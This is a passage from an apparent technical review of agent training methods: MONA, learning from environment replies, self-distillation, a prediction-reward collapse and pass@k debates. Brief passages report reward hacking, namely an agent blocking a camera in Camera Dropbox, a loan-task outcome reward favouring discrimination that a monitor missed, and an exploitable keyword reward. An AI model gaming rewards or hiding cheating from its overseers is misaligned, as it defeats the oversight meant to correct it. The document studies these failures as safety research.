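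Farquhar and colleagues have a partial answer to the first argument. Suppose the overseer can accurately predict how well an expert would do from any position, written $V_{\text{exp}}$. MONA then chooses

$$\arg\max_a \left(r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{\text{exp}}(s')\right]\right)$$

which is the best action available if the expert takes over afterwards. By a standard theorem, an agent that always acts this way does at least as well as the expert, so approval can take an agent further than imitation does. But this is an improvement of one step. Going further would require the overseer to predict the results of an agent better than the expert, which is hard to do without observing any.

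They also point out that AlphaGo could trust its results because the rules of Go define winning exactly. In the loan task, the outcome reward favoured discrimination, and the monitor missed it. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the measured outcome or the overseer's foresight is less reliable for a given task. For a proof that a computer can check, there seems to be little reason to stop rewarding the outcome. For an agent told to increase a company's profits, a high score is much weaker evidence that it behaved well.

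There is little evidence so far on how much MONA would reduce an agent's ability in practice. Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with two trained classifiers, one predicting the intended behaviour and the other the trick. In the best run, the agent never used the trick but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the agent may have needed more training. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think it is enough to monitor and correct bad behaviour. They intend it for agents whose mistakes people can no longer reliably detect.

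A developer can also compromise between the two methods by crediting each action with rewards from only a limited number of later steps, called the horizon. In Camera Dropbox, when the approval was noisy, an intermediate horizon let the agent complete the task reliably without learning to block the camera. The researchers could find that horizon because they could see when the agent cheated. MONA is meant for situations where the overseer can't detect cheating, so she couldn't use it to tell when the horizon has become too long.

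## Learning from what the environment returns

Approval, preferences and final scores are judgements of what an agent did. The environment also returns output after every action, without anyone having to judge the action. When attempt C edits the wrong file, the test log may show which function failed, on which line, and what input triggered the error. The outcome reward reduces all of this to a 0. Much of a log, such as its timestamps, is useless for learning, but a programmer would still find the log far more useful than the 0.

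Standard agent training masks these replies out of the loss, which some researchers regard as a waste of the best signal available.

### A prediction that the world can contradict

In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton stated this view strongly. He said that knowing something means being able to predict what will happen if you act in a certain way. A learner predicts, acts, and changes if the result surprises it. He argued that language models have learned to predict what a person would say, but don't change when something unexpected follows from what they say themselves. Patel objected that next-token prediction is exactly a guess followed by a correction. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not "what the world will give them in response".

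This describes standard reinforcement learning for agents well. Because of the mask, an error message doesn't itself contribute to the update, even if the model considered it almost impossible. The claim is partly overstated, though, because pretraining text contains some replies as well as statements, so a model does learn to predict replies.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton set out a wider programme in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They want agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and observations, with rewards based on the effects of those actions in the environment instead of the advance human judgements that MONA relies on. In the interview, Sutton added that an agent can test its knowledge about a stream of experience against the stream itself, so it can keep learning for as long as it acts.

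Patel agreed that most future computation would go into learning from experience, but he defended imitation as a starting point because a model has to get some answers right before training can reinforce them. He cited models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a model can compute the consequences of assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. He also denied that imitation supplies prior knowledge, because such knowledge has to be about a right answer, and there is no right answer without a goal.

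However, Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be harmful. He objected because, in the past, researchers who started that way became attached to it, and methods that learned from experience overtook theirs. How much imitation helps an agent that will later learn from experience is therefore an empirical question.

### Trying actions the expert didn't take

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* tests an intermediate method that uses expert records but no rewards. For each situation $s_i$ in the records, the developers collect $K$ alternatives to the expert's action, mostly from the model. They carry out each alternative $a_i^j$ and record what the environment returns, $s_i^j$. On a travel website, for example, the model might enter an invalid date and get an error message.

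The first of two methods trains the model to predict these results:

$$L_{\text{world}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j)$$

The model then trains on the expert's actions as usual. The total number of updates is the same as for plain imitation. The method is called implicit world modelling because the agent's own parameters learn how the environment behaves, without a separate simulator. On ALFWorld, 21,031 expert actions yielded 189,279 examples. On WebShop, the model predicted a short description of the next page. In a search environment, it predicted summaries of the documents, because most of the documents' text had little to do with the query.

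The second method is called self-reflection. The model sees the expert's action, several alternatives and the result of each, and writes a thought $c_i^j$ explaining why the expert's action is better. It then trains to produce that thought and the expert's action $a_i$ from the situation alone:

$$L_{\text{reflect}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(c_i^j, a_i \mid s_i)$$

If the expert clicked on a blue shirt for $15 and the model tried a red one for $30, the thought might be that the red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 budget. The lesson of staying within budget applies to other purchases too.

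The developers tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight environments, covering household tasks, science experiments, travel planning, two kinds of tool use, search, shopping and general web navigation. Both methods beat imitation in all 24 combinations of model and environment. The gains ranged from less than a point on search to 18.4 points on WebShop, the shopping environment. Reflection helped most with travel planning, where it raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 17.2 to 32.2 per cent. On general web navigation, the same model improved only from 4.9 to 8.5 per cent.

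The developers then trained with GRPO from each starting point. The table gives success rates in per cent for the same Llama model.

| Starting point | ALFWorld before GRPO | ALFWorld after | WebShop before GRPO | WebShop after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent training | 25.0 | 83.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Imitation | 80.5 | 93.8 | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| World modelling, then imitation | 85.9 | 97.7 | 58.6 | 91.4 |
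| Self-reflection | 85.2 | 98.5 | 58.2 | 89.8 |

The WebShop results support Patel. Without demonstrations, the model had no successes to reinforce and learned almost nothing, but after imitation it reached 80.5 per cent. A model can start with very few successes, though. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved only 0.8 per cent of the shopping tasks at first, and GRPO alone raised it to 64.8. The last two rows could also support Sutton, since experience of the model's own actions added about ten points on WebShop, and GRPO after imitation didn't close that gap.

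Seeing the results seems to matter for reflection. When the Llama model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, training on those reasons lowered its WebShop score from 47.3 to 25.0. But even when it sees the results, the model is given the action it has to justify, so some of its reasons are rationalisations. In one published example, a customer wants blue wireless headphones for under $130. The model rejects the blue pair with ears partly because it "may not be the desired style", although the customer never mentioned style.

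World modelling kept improving as the number of alternative actions grew, while reflection worked best with two to four. A longer list is more likely to contain another good action, which the model, when reflecting, then has to explain was wrong. Both methods need an environment that can return to each of the expert's situations.

### Predicting replies during reinforcement learning

An agent in reinforcement learning is already acting and getting replies, so it can learn to predict them without any expert records. *ECHO* (2026) does this for agents that type commands into a terminal. It adds a second term to the GRPO loss:

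$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{env}}, \qquad L_{\text{env}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{t \in O'} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

$O'$ is the set of reply tokens chosen for training, and $Z$ is the number of all reply tokens in the attempt. Every chosen reply gets the same small positive weight, whatever the attempt's result. Simply removing the mask would instead give the replies the attempt's advantage. The model can now learn from the logs of eight failed attempts at a task, whereas under GRPO it would learn nothing from them. This adds almost no computation, because the program has already computed the probabilities of the reply tokens.

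In *Agentic World Models*, an overview of this work, Wolfe reports that the developers used 8,870 tasks, with 100 held out for testing. Compared with GRPO alone, the added term doubled the pass rates of Qwen3 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder set of command-line tasks. With the term, models with 8 billion parameters reached GRPO's best score in 1.5 to 2.3 times fewer training steps. The agents also ran out of time in 9 per cent of attempts, down from 19.8 per cent.

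One comparison is relevant to the dispute between Sutton and Patel. On tasks like those in training, a model trained with the added term and no demonstrations performed as well as one that first imitated about 15,000 expert trajectories and then trained with GRPO. On Terminal-Bench, it recovered roughly half of the benefit of imitation. Demonstrations therefore seem to teach, in part, how a terminal responds, which an agent can discover for itself.

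The weight $\lambda$ has to be small, between 0.01 and 0.05. If it is much larger, the agent can drift towards commands that earn little reward but have easily predicted output. The developers also tried training on the replies alone, without any verifier. The agent improved on familiar tasks but stalled on hard ones, where much of what it learned to predict was the result of its own malformed commands. Removing the attempts that contained these commands solved the problem.

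Some replies are also much better training material than others. Wolfe describes a follow-up, *True Agents Model the World*, in which agents wrote programs in Forth, a little-used programming language. Training them to predict only the output of code worked better than training them to predict pages of documentation as well, because the output follows rules that apply to new programs, while a page can be memorised. Even so, performance on the Forth test tasks collapsed after about 500 steps, probably because of overfitting. A web research agent showed signs of overfitting after a single pass through its tasks.

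### Writing the prediction down before acting

The agents described so far learn to predict, but they don't have to make predictions while they work. *Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to write a forecast before each action. The forecast briefly describes what is likely to happen and gives an estimate $q$ of the chance that the plan will succeed.

The developers first tried to teach forecasting by fine-tuning the agent on examples and then using reinforcement learning. The agent learned to write text that looked like forecasts but was often wrong. They call this the format-capability gap, and think it arises because late training stages can draw out an ability the model already has but struggle to create a new one. They therefore moved forecasting practice into mid-training. They had a language model read the rest of each recorded trajectory, summarise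 what was coming and estimate the chance of success, then inserted this text before the action. Fine-tuning then taught the agent a fixed format for its forecasts.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning checks the forecasts against what happens. Write $I$ for the outcome, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The reward for the estimate is

$$R_{\text{calib}} = I - (q - I)^2$$

If the true chance of success is $p$, the average penalty is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is smallest when $q = p$. An agent with a 70 per cent chance of success has an average penalty of 0.21 if it writes 70 per cent and 0.30 if it writes 100 per cent. The agent therefore does best by giving an honest estimate, and the training program can use $q$ as a step score for the action that follows.

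Another reward checks whether keywords from the forecast appear later in the attempt. It is easier to exploit because an agent can predict something that is bound to happen. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on search and mathematics with a 2-billion-parameter model and report that it consistently beat their other training methods. The failure of late training may be partly due to the limited capacity of such a small model.

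### The model as its own teacher

A prediction loss trains the model to predict the environment's reply, but doesn't directly teach it what to do differently. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses the reply to correct the model's output directly. Its method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), relies on the model's frequent ability to recognize its mistake after reading the error message.

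The model first writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$ and gets feedback $f$. The program then runs the same answer through the model again with the feedback in the prompt. This second pass acts as the teacher. At each position, training moves the model's original probabilities towards the teacher's:

$$L_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_t \text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\right)$$

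KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The program holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during the update. Otherwise the update could move the teacher towards the student instead of using the feedback to improve the student.

In one example, the model has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$, and it ends the range at `n + 1`, as Python requires. The feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the model originally gave the `+` a probability of 0.8 and gives it 0.2 after reading the feedback, while the probability of a closing bracket rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The advantage of a token $v$ is

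$$\hat{A}_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

which is about −1.4 for the `+` and +1.9 for the bracket. Elsewhere the two passes largely agree, so the advantages are close to zero. The update names the wrong token and also supplies a better one, as imitation would, but at a point the model reached by itself.

This resembles RELACE's hindsight ratio, with feedback in place of the final state. Unlike RELACE, SDPO doesn't multiply the ratio by the reward, so it can still encourage some tokens in a failed attempt. If SDPO worked well on attempt C, the log would lower the probability of the wrong edit and barely change the probabilities of the tokens at the start of the trace.

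The main test measured how many of 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest questions, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters could solve. The model solved 27.9 per cent before training, 41.2 per cent after GRPO and 48.8 per cent after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The model seems to have practised on the same problems, with half of the final tests available during training, so these scores reflect its ability to learn a given set of problems more than its ability to solve new ones.

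Both the content of the feedback and the token-level credit contributed to the gain. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the teacher's advantages over each answer, so that every token in it got the same credit, the method still beat GRPO. Giving each token its own credit improved it further.

The teacher's prompt could include the environment's output, a correct answer from another attempt at the same question, or both. After 60 training steps, the model solved 39.9 per cent of the problems with the output alone, 42.6 with a correct answer alone and 48.3 with both. With the output alone, it did no better than GRPO's final score, though GRPO had trained for longer. Error messages were most useful when combined with a correct answer, which requires a verifier to identify.

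SDPO also works when the only feedback is a score, by showing the teacher a successful attempt. On science questions and single tool calls, SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent and GRPO averaged 66.6, although GRPO scored higher in three of the ten individual comparisons. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average.

The method depends on the model's ability to use feedback well. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it did worse than GRPO. The teacher's assessment of a token can also be wrong, so its advantages are biased, unlike those based on actual rewards. Each attempt in these tests was a single answer. In a long agent trajectory, the model would have to trace an error message back to one of dozens of earlier steps, which is harder.

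### An agent that learned to be predictable

If learning to predict is useful, a developer might reward the agent for predicting well. Wang (2026), an independent researcher, tried this in 74 training runs, reported in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. The runs used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly on ALFWorld and WebShop, and Wang registered predictions about the results in advance.

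At each step on ALFWorld, the agent predicted its next location, whether it would see any objects, and the state of any container. A program compared this with the next observation and gave it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The agent's reward for the step was

$$r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$, while completing the task earned 10. Over an attempt these rewards add up to at most 0.1, so they look harmless. They also look like reward shaping, but the guarantee for shaping doesn't apply, because $\Phi$ scores the agent's own predictions instead of the state of the environment.

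On both benchmarks, every run that combined this reward with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation collapsed. The 4-billion-parameter model finally completed only 0.7 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 42.9 per cent for GRPO alone. Its predictions had become perfect, but its attempts ran to the 50-step limit without achieving anything. The title refers to the old puzzle of why, if the brain tries to minimise surprise as some theories hold, an animal doesn't just stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

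The cause lies in groups where every attempt fails. The task rewards are then equal, so the only differences come from the prediction rewards. (The agent also lost a little for invalid actions, which can be ignored here.) If $s_i$ is the total change in prediction score in attempt $i$, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar{s}}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

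and $\lambda$ cancels. Suppose four failed attempts have totals of 1, 0, 0 and −1. Their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 0.001. In Wang's runs the advantages reached 5 to 9, because the program normalised across all the steps in a group at once. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.03 or 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse.

Training on groups where every attempt failed therefore pushed the agent, at full strength, to be predictable. It moved towards familiar situations and succeeded less often, which produced more of these groups. On WebShop, which gives partial scores, this could happen even when the attempts didn't fail completely, because differences in prediction outweighed small differences in the task score.

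Removing the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse, and the model completed 52.9 per cent of the tasks. But it completed 57.9 per cent with the same change and no prediction reward, so the reward brought no benefit. Leaving out the groups of failures also prevented collapse. Once an agent had collapsed, lowering $\lambda$ or changing the normalisation didn't reverse it. A version of GiGPO that normalises within groups in this way also collapsed with the same reward, but PPO, which doesn't normalise this way, did not.

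### Placebo predictions

Wang then used the same information in an auxiliary loss added to the GRPO loss. This loss trained the model to write the correct prediction for each situation, much as in *ECHO*, but the target was a few features instead of the whole reply. It changes what the model predicts in a situation without directly rewarding the actions that led there. It also is not divided by the standard deviation, so a small weight stays small.

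This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 42.9, 40.7 and 48.6 per cent in three runs to 68.6, 57.9 and 52.1 per cent. To test whether knowledge of the environment caused the improvement, Wang replaced the correct predictions with placebos. The table gives the success rate, in per cent, for the first run of each version.

| Training | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
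|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| GRPO with twice as many passes over the data | 48.6 | 39.3 |
| Auxiliary loss on correct predictions | 68.6 | 65.0 |
| Auxiliary loss on correct predictions, shuffled between situations | 81.4 | 73.6 |
| Auxiliary loss on predictions filled with random vocabulary | 87.1 | 71.4 |
| Auxiliary loss on random words without the format | 67.9 | 57.9 |

The placebos did at least as well as the correct predictions, so the gain can't have come from learning how the household works. Extra computation doesn't explain it either, and adding random noise to the updates didn't reproduce it. Wang concludes that training on some extra text acts as a regulariser, which keeps the policy from settling too early on a narrow way of behaving. It remains unclear exactly why nonsense does this so well.

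The auxiliary loss sometimes hurt performance. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of the three runs with correct predictions at full weight collapsed completely, and the third reached 85.0 per cent. The only run with shuffled predictions reached 79.3 per cent. On WebShop, one run with correct predictions finished 3 points above its baseline and the other finished 14 points below.

Wang suggests that much of the gain other researchers attribute to world models may come from the same effect. The evidence comes from one family of models, trained for a quarter of the usual number of attempts, and many versions were run only once. The target was also very coarse, whereas a terminal's full reply contains far more that an agent could use. Models trained with *ECHO* became better at predicting the replies in another agent's logs. That shows they learned something about terminals, but not that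 this knowledge made them succeed more often. Repeating the training with shuffled replies would test this directly.

The case for learning from the content of the environment's reply is stronger when the reply helps the agent choose a better action. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, the agent improved with reasons based on the results but got worse with reasons written without them. SDPO likewise gained about six points when the teacher was given the environment's output as well as a correct answer.

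## Is knowledge of how to act missing from pretraining, or unused?

SDPO helps only if reading an error message makes the model assign more probability to a better action, so it relies on knowledge the model already has. Much of agent training may work this way. Web text contains few records of agents at work, but a model could still have learned how to act from manuals, forum threads and code, but rarely use that knowledge. Reward would then only have to make useful actions more frequent. If the model hasn't learned how to act, training has to teach it, which is much harder for a method that reinforces only what the model has tried.

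A language model gives every possible output some probability, so no action is strictly absent. In practice, learning depends on the model's chance of success before training, $p$. A model can still learn from a task with GRPO when $p$ is 1 or 2 per cent, although most groups of attempts contain no success. If $p$ is one in a million, 10,000 groups of eight attempts have only an 8 per cent chance of containing at least one success.

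A developer should spend her budget on tasks, verifiers and attempts if the model takes competent actions rarely, but she needs action data first if the probability of those actions is negligible, as Patel argued in defending imitation as a starting point. A small difference in initial ability can determine whether training works. In the WebShop runs described earlier, GRPO worked well for a model that initially solved just under 1 per cent of tasks, but hardly at all for one that solved none.

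*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) considers how the answer affects research spending. If reinforcement learning only makes agents more reliable at tasks they could already sometimes do, pretraining limits what they can learn to do, and money is better spent on pretraining and data. If it adds abilities, better algorithms and exploration can raise that limit. The view that the knowledge is present but unused therefore favours using reinforcement learning for tasks the model can already sometimes do and adding training data for the rest.

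### Pretrained parameters in a simulated home

*Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (Li, Puig and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of whether language pretraining helps with acting at all. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to imitate 20,000 expert demonstrations in VirtualHome, a simulated home. The hardest tasks combined familiar things in new ways. For example, plates and fridges both appeared in training goals, but no training goal involved putting a plate in a fridge. On these tasks, they reported a 43.6 per cent improvement in completion over their baselines.

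The baselines were simpler kinds of network, so pretraining doesn't account for all of that gain. The same network trained from random starting parameters completed 47.0 per cent of the novel tasks, compared with 58.2 per cent with pretraining. That 11.2-point difference is a better estimate of what pretraining contributed. On familiar tasks, the network without pretraining did slightly better, completing 90.8 per cent compared with 87.6 per cent.

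Pretraining seems to have helped by making the network better at handling sequences in general, rather than by teaching it about kitchens. Li and colleagues scrambled the vocabulary so that a request to put a fork on a table became a string of unrelated words, and with 20,000 demonstrations the pretrained model still completed 58.8 per cent of novel tasks. When they froze the pretrained parameters and trained only the added parts, the score was 17.0 per cent. These results show little sign of an unused ability to act in the pretrained model. However, that model, GPT-2, was tiny by current standards, and the much larger frozen model in Yao and colleagues' tests did well from prompting alone.

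### Looking for rare abilities with many attempts

A success rate over single attempts doesn't show whether a model lacks an ability or only uses it rarely. Suppose one model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each task on any attempt, and another always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have an average success rate of 10 per cent. With 50 attempts at each task, the first model solves nearly all of them at least once, while the second still solves only a tenth.

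Pass@k, the measure Meituan used to judge its mid-training, shows this difference. If the attempts are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A task with a 2 per cent success rate therefore has a pass@100 of about 87 per cent. Researchers usually make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ successes, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ attempts includes a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

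Two successes in 100 attempts, for example, give a pass@10 of 19 per cent. Researchers test what reinforcement learning added by comparing the model before and after training as $k$ grows. The original model should catch up if training only made existing solutions more frequent, whereas the trained model should stay ahead if it gained new abilities.

### The dispute over mathematics

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for mathematics, programming and questions about images. It used Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better at $k = 1$, but the original models overtook them as $k$ grew. At $k = 128$ on one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher before training than after.

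In one run, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and held out another 821. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
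| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training made the model far more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Less varied output explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's sampling to match the original's, the original still solved more problems. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, the original solved all 19 problems that one trained model solved, plus four more. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, four were solved only by the original and one only by the trained model.

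By contrast, a Qwen model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above the original model at every $k$. For mathematics, then, the evidence suggests that training with reward brings out abilities a model already has, while training on a better model's data adds new ones.

Later papers disagree. According to Zhu and colleagues, whose experiments are described below, Mingjie Liu and others found that much longer training widened the range of problems a model could solve, while Lifan Yuan and others attributed apparent gains to new combinations of existing skills. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers Yue and colleagues' question in its title. Yue and colleagues suggested that the limit might come from training on single answers, without an environment that could give a model new experience.

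### Attempts and turns

An agent can use extra computation to make more attempts or to take more turns in each attempt. Zhai and colleagues therefore defined Pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each may last at most $T$ turns. For example, an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director may first have to search for the director's name. If it is allowed only one search per attempt, more attempts may not help.

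Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 200 questions and tested it on 100 that needed two linked searches. With 64 attempts per question, each of up to five turns, the model solved 77 questions before training and 81 afterwards, gaining five and losing one. Imitating expert trajectories for the same training questions lowered the number solved to 73. They conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do.

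The evidence for this is weak. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changed questions would split at least this unevenly 22 per cent of the time. Success on a single attempt also fell from 36.3 to 33.5 per cent, so the training may not have worked well. The researchers explain the gain as a shift towards strategies the model already had, which fits unused knowledge better than missing knowledge.

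They also treat a gap that widens with $k$ as a sign of new ability, but greater reliability can produce the same pattern. Suppose training raises the success rate on a hard task from 0.5 to 5 per cent. The gap is 4.5 points for one attempt and about 69 points for 64 attempts, and it almost disappears by 1,000.

In a much broader test, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on FrozenLake, BFCL, DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL (*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*). In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees which tests fail, and revises it. In InterCode-SQL, it queries a database. The trained models stayed ahead of the originals with up to 128 attempts per task, unlike in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The same happened with PPO and GiGPO, and on Terminal-Bench.

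The advantage depended on having enough turns. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight attempts. The full limit was 70 turns for FrozenLake, 24 for BFCL and 10 for the other two.

| Task | Original, quarter of the turns | GRPO, quarter | BudgetMix, quarter | Original, all turns | GRPO, all | BudgetMix, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
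| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

With a quarter of the turns, GRPO's benefit disappeared. The 8-billion-parameter model even fell from 42.8 to 31.5 per cent on DeepCoder-MT. Short limits make some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks impossible, but that can't explain the results on the other two benchmarks, where an agent can submit a complete program or query on its first turn.

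Ordinary outcome reward gives a program that passes on the tenth try the same score as one that passes on the first. BudgetMix addresses this by randomly varying the turn limit between tasks during training and stating it in the prompt, so early mistakes reduce the expected reward more. The trained model beat the original under tight limits as well.

### Are the single actions any better?

Zhu and colleagues next compared the models' choices in identical situations. They collected an equal number of intermediate states from each model's attempts and sampled 16 next actions from each model at every state. In FrozenLake, they could calculate the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, they ran each proposed program and measured the share of tests it passed.

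The trained 4-billion-parameter model chose better actions on average in only 42.8 per cent of FrozenLake states and 46.8 per cent of DeepCoder-MT states. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33 while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.10.

The pattern reversed after a mistake. In FrozenLake, the researchers made a random move that took the agent further from its goal, and in DeepCoder-MT they had a smaller model damage a program so that it passed fewer tests. The trained model then chose the better action in 65.7 per cent of FrozenLake states and 67.3 per cent of DeepCoder-MT states. It also finished the task more often than the original model, in 51.3 per cent of FrozenLake attempts compared with 38.6 per cent, and in 38.5 per cent of DeepCoder-MT attempts compared with 22.9 per cent. On BFCL, it corrected 41.4 per cent of failed tool calls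 in its next action, compared with 27.2 per cent for the original.

The action scores are also biased, so the trained model's ordinary actions may be better than their scores indicate. A draft program that passes few tests may still be a good move if the test results help the agent write the next draft. A FrozenLake move that is best under perfect play may be a poor choice for an agent that makes mistakes. The results after errors are more convincing because the success rates of the continuations agree with the action scores.

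Better recovery from mistakes could explain why the trained agents stayed ahead over 128 attempts, even if training taught them no entirely new actions. Suppose both models make a mistake on one step in five, and any mistake they fail to repair ends the attempt. On a 50-step task, an original model that repairs half its mistakes succeeds about 0.5 per cent of the time, while a trained model that repairs four out of five succeeds 13 per cent of the time. Over 128 attempts, the original has a 48 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and the trained model is almost certain to. A model answering a maths question has no environment to reveal its mistakes along the way, which may be one reason why Yue and colleagues saw the original models catch up.

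On this evidence, the models could already take many of the right actions but could rarely take enough of them in sequence. It is less clear whether they learned those actions in pretraining. Zhai and colleagues started from a model already tuned to follow instructions, and one of the additional models that Zhu and colleagues tested had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. Both papers call the starting point a base model. Their results show what reinforcement learning added to that model, but the model may have learned to act after pretraining.

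### How predictable is a competent agent?

*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on an open model for command-line work, describes a way to look for this knowledge during pretraining itself. The developers keep some trajectories from competent agents out of the training data and measure how well the model predicts them, in bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_t \log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

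Here $B$ is the length of the text in bytes, so models with different vocabularies get comparable scores. A lower score means the model predicts the agents' behaviour better. The measure requires no new attempts, and it can improve while the model still fails every task, leaving pass@k at zero. The developers use it in pretraining and mid-training, together with tests of individual skills.

A 40-byte command has a probability of about one in a million at 0.5 bits per byte, and about one in a thousand at 0.25. These are probabilities of that exact text, so a model that prefers a different command with the same effect gets a worse score without being less competent. A model can also predict most of a long trajectory well and miss the one choice that decides the task. And because the model always continues from the competent agent's history, the score doesn't measure how it would recover from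 its own mistakes.

A falling score therefore shows that the model is learning something from its training data, but this could be how to act or just what agent logs look like. A sharper test would compare the probabilities the model gives to a right and a wrong command, written in the same format, in situations taken from the trajectories. *IQuest-Q1* evidently holds that the model needs more examples of acting. It describes suitable trajectories as scarce and limited in range, so its developers built more than a million runnable tasks from code repositories and had an agent attempt each one.

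Zhu and colleagues compared how probable their two models' actions on Terminal-Bench were under the original model. The average negative log-likelihood per action was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the original's own. A typical action from the trained model was therefore about one-seventh as probable, a gap that repeated sampling can easily overcome. Over ten actions, though, a sevenfold difference at each step compounds to a factor of about 300 million.

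Whole trajectories differed far more. The trained model assigned its own successful attempts a total log-probability about 228 higher than the original model did. For the original model's successful attempts, the trained model's total was 26 higher. Zhu and colleagues infer that training taught the model to combine familiar actions reliably into long sequences. However, the trajectory totals include thoughts and the action scores don't, so part of the difference may come from new reasoning or just new wording. An agent also doesn't need to reproduce an exact trajectory to succeed.

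### What pass@k can miss

A model can get the right answer without being able to solve the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. For school word problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The AIME check covered only six or seven problems per model, and some of those had no sound solution. Guessing is much less of a concern in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests, and the original models overtook the trained ones there too.

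Failing every attempt doesn't prove that a model can't do a task either. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt will fail all 128 attempts 28 per cent of the time. But given enough attempts, even random typing would solve any task, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Whether a model counts as able to do a task therefore depends on $k$, the number of attempts allowed. A sensible $k$ is the number of attempts that training would make at the task. For the run in the table, that was about 230 per training problem, assuming one batch per step, so 256 was a reasonable limit.

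The original model may also have been trained on some of the test problems and their solutions. It might then recite a solution once in a few hundred attempts. That would count as ability under pass@k, and a person checking the reasoning would find nothing wrong with it. MATH has been public since 2021, so this may have affected some of Yue and colleagues' results. One of their programming tests is less likely to have been in the pretraining data, because its problems date from August 2024 to January 2025.

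### Removing the action records

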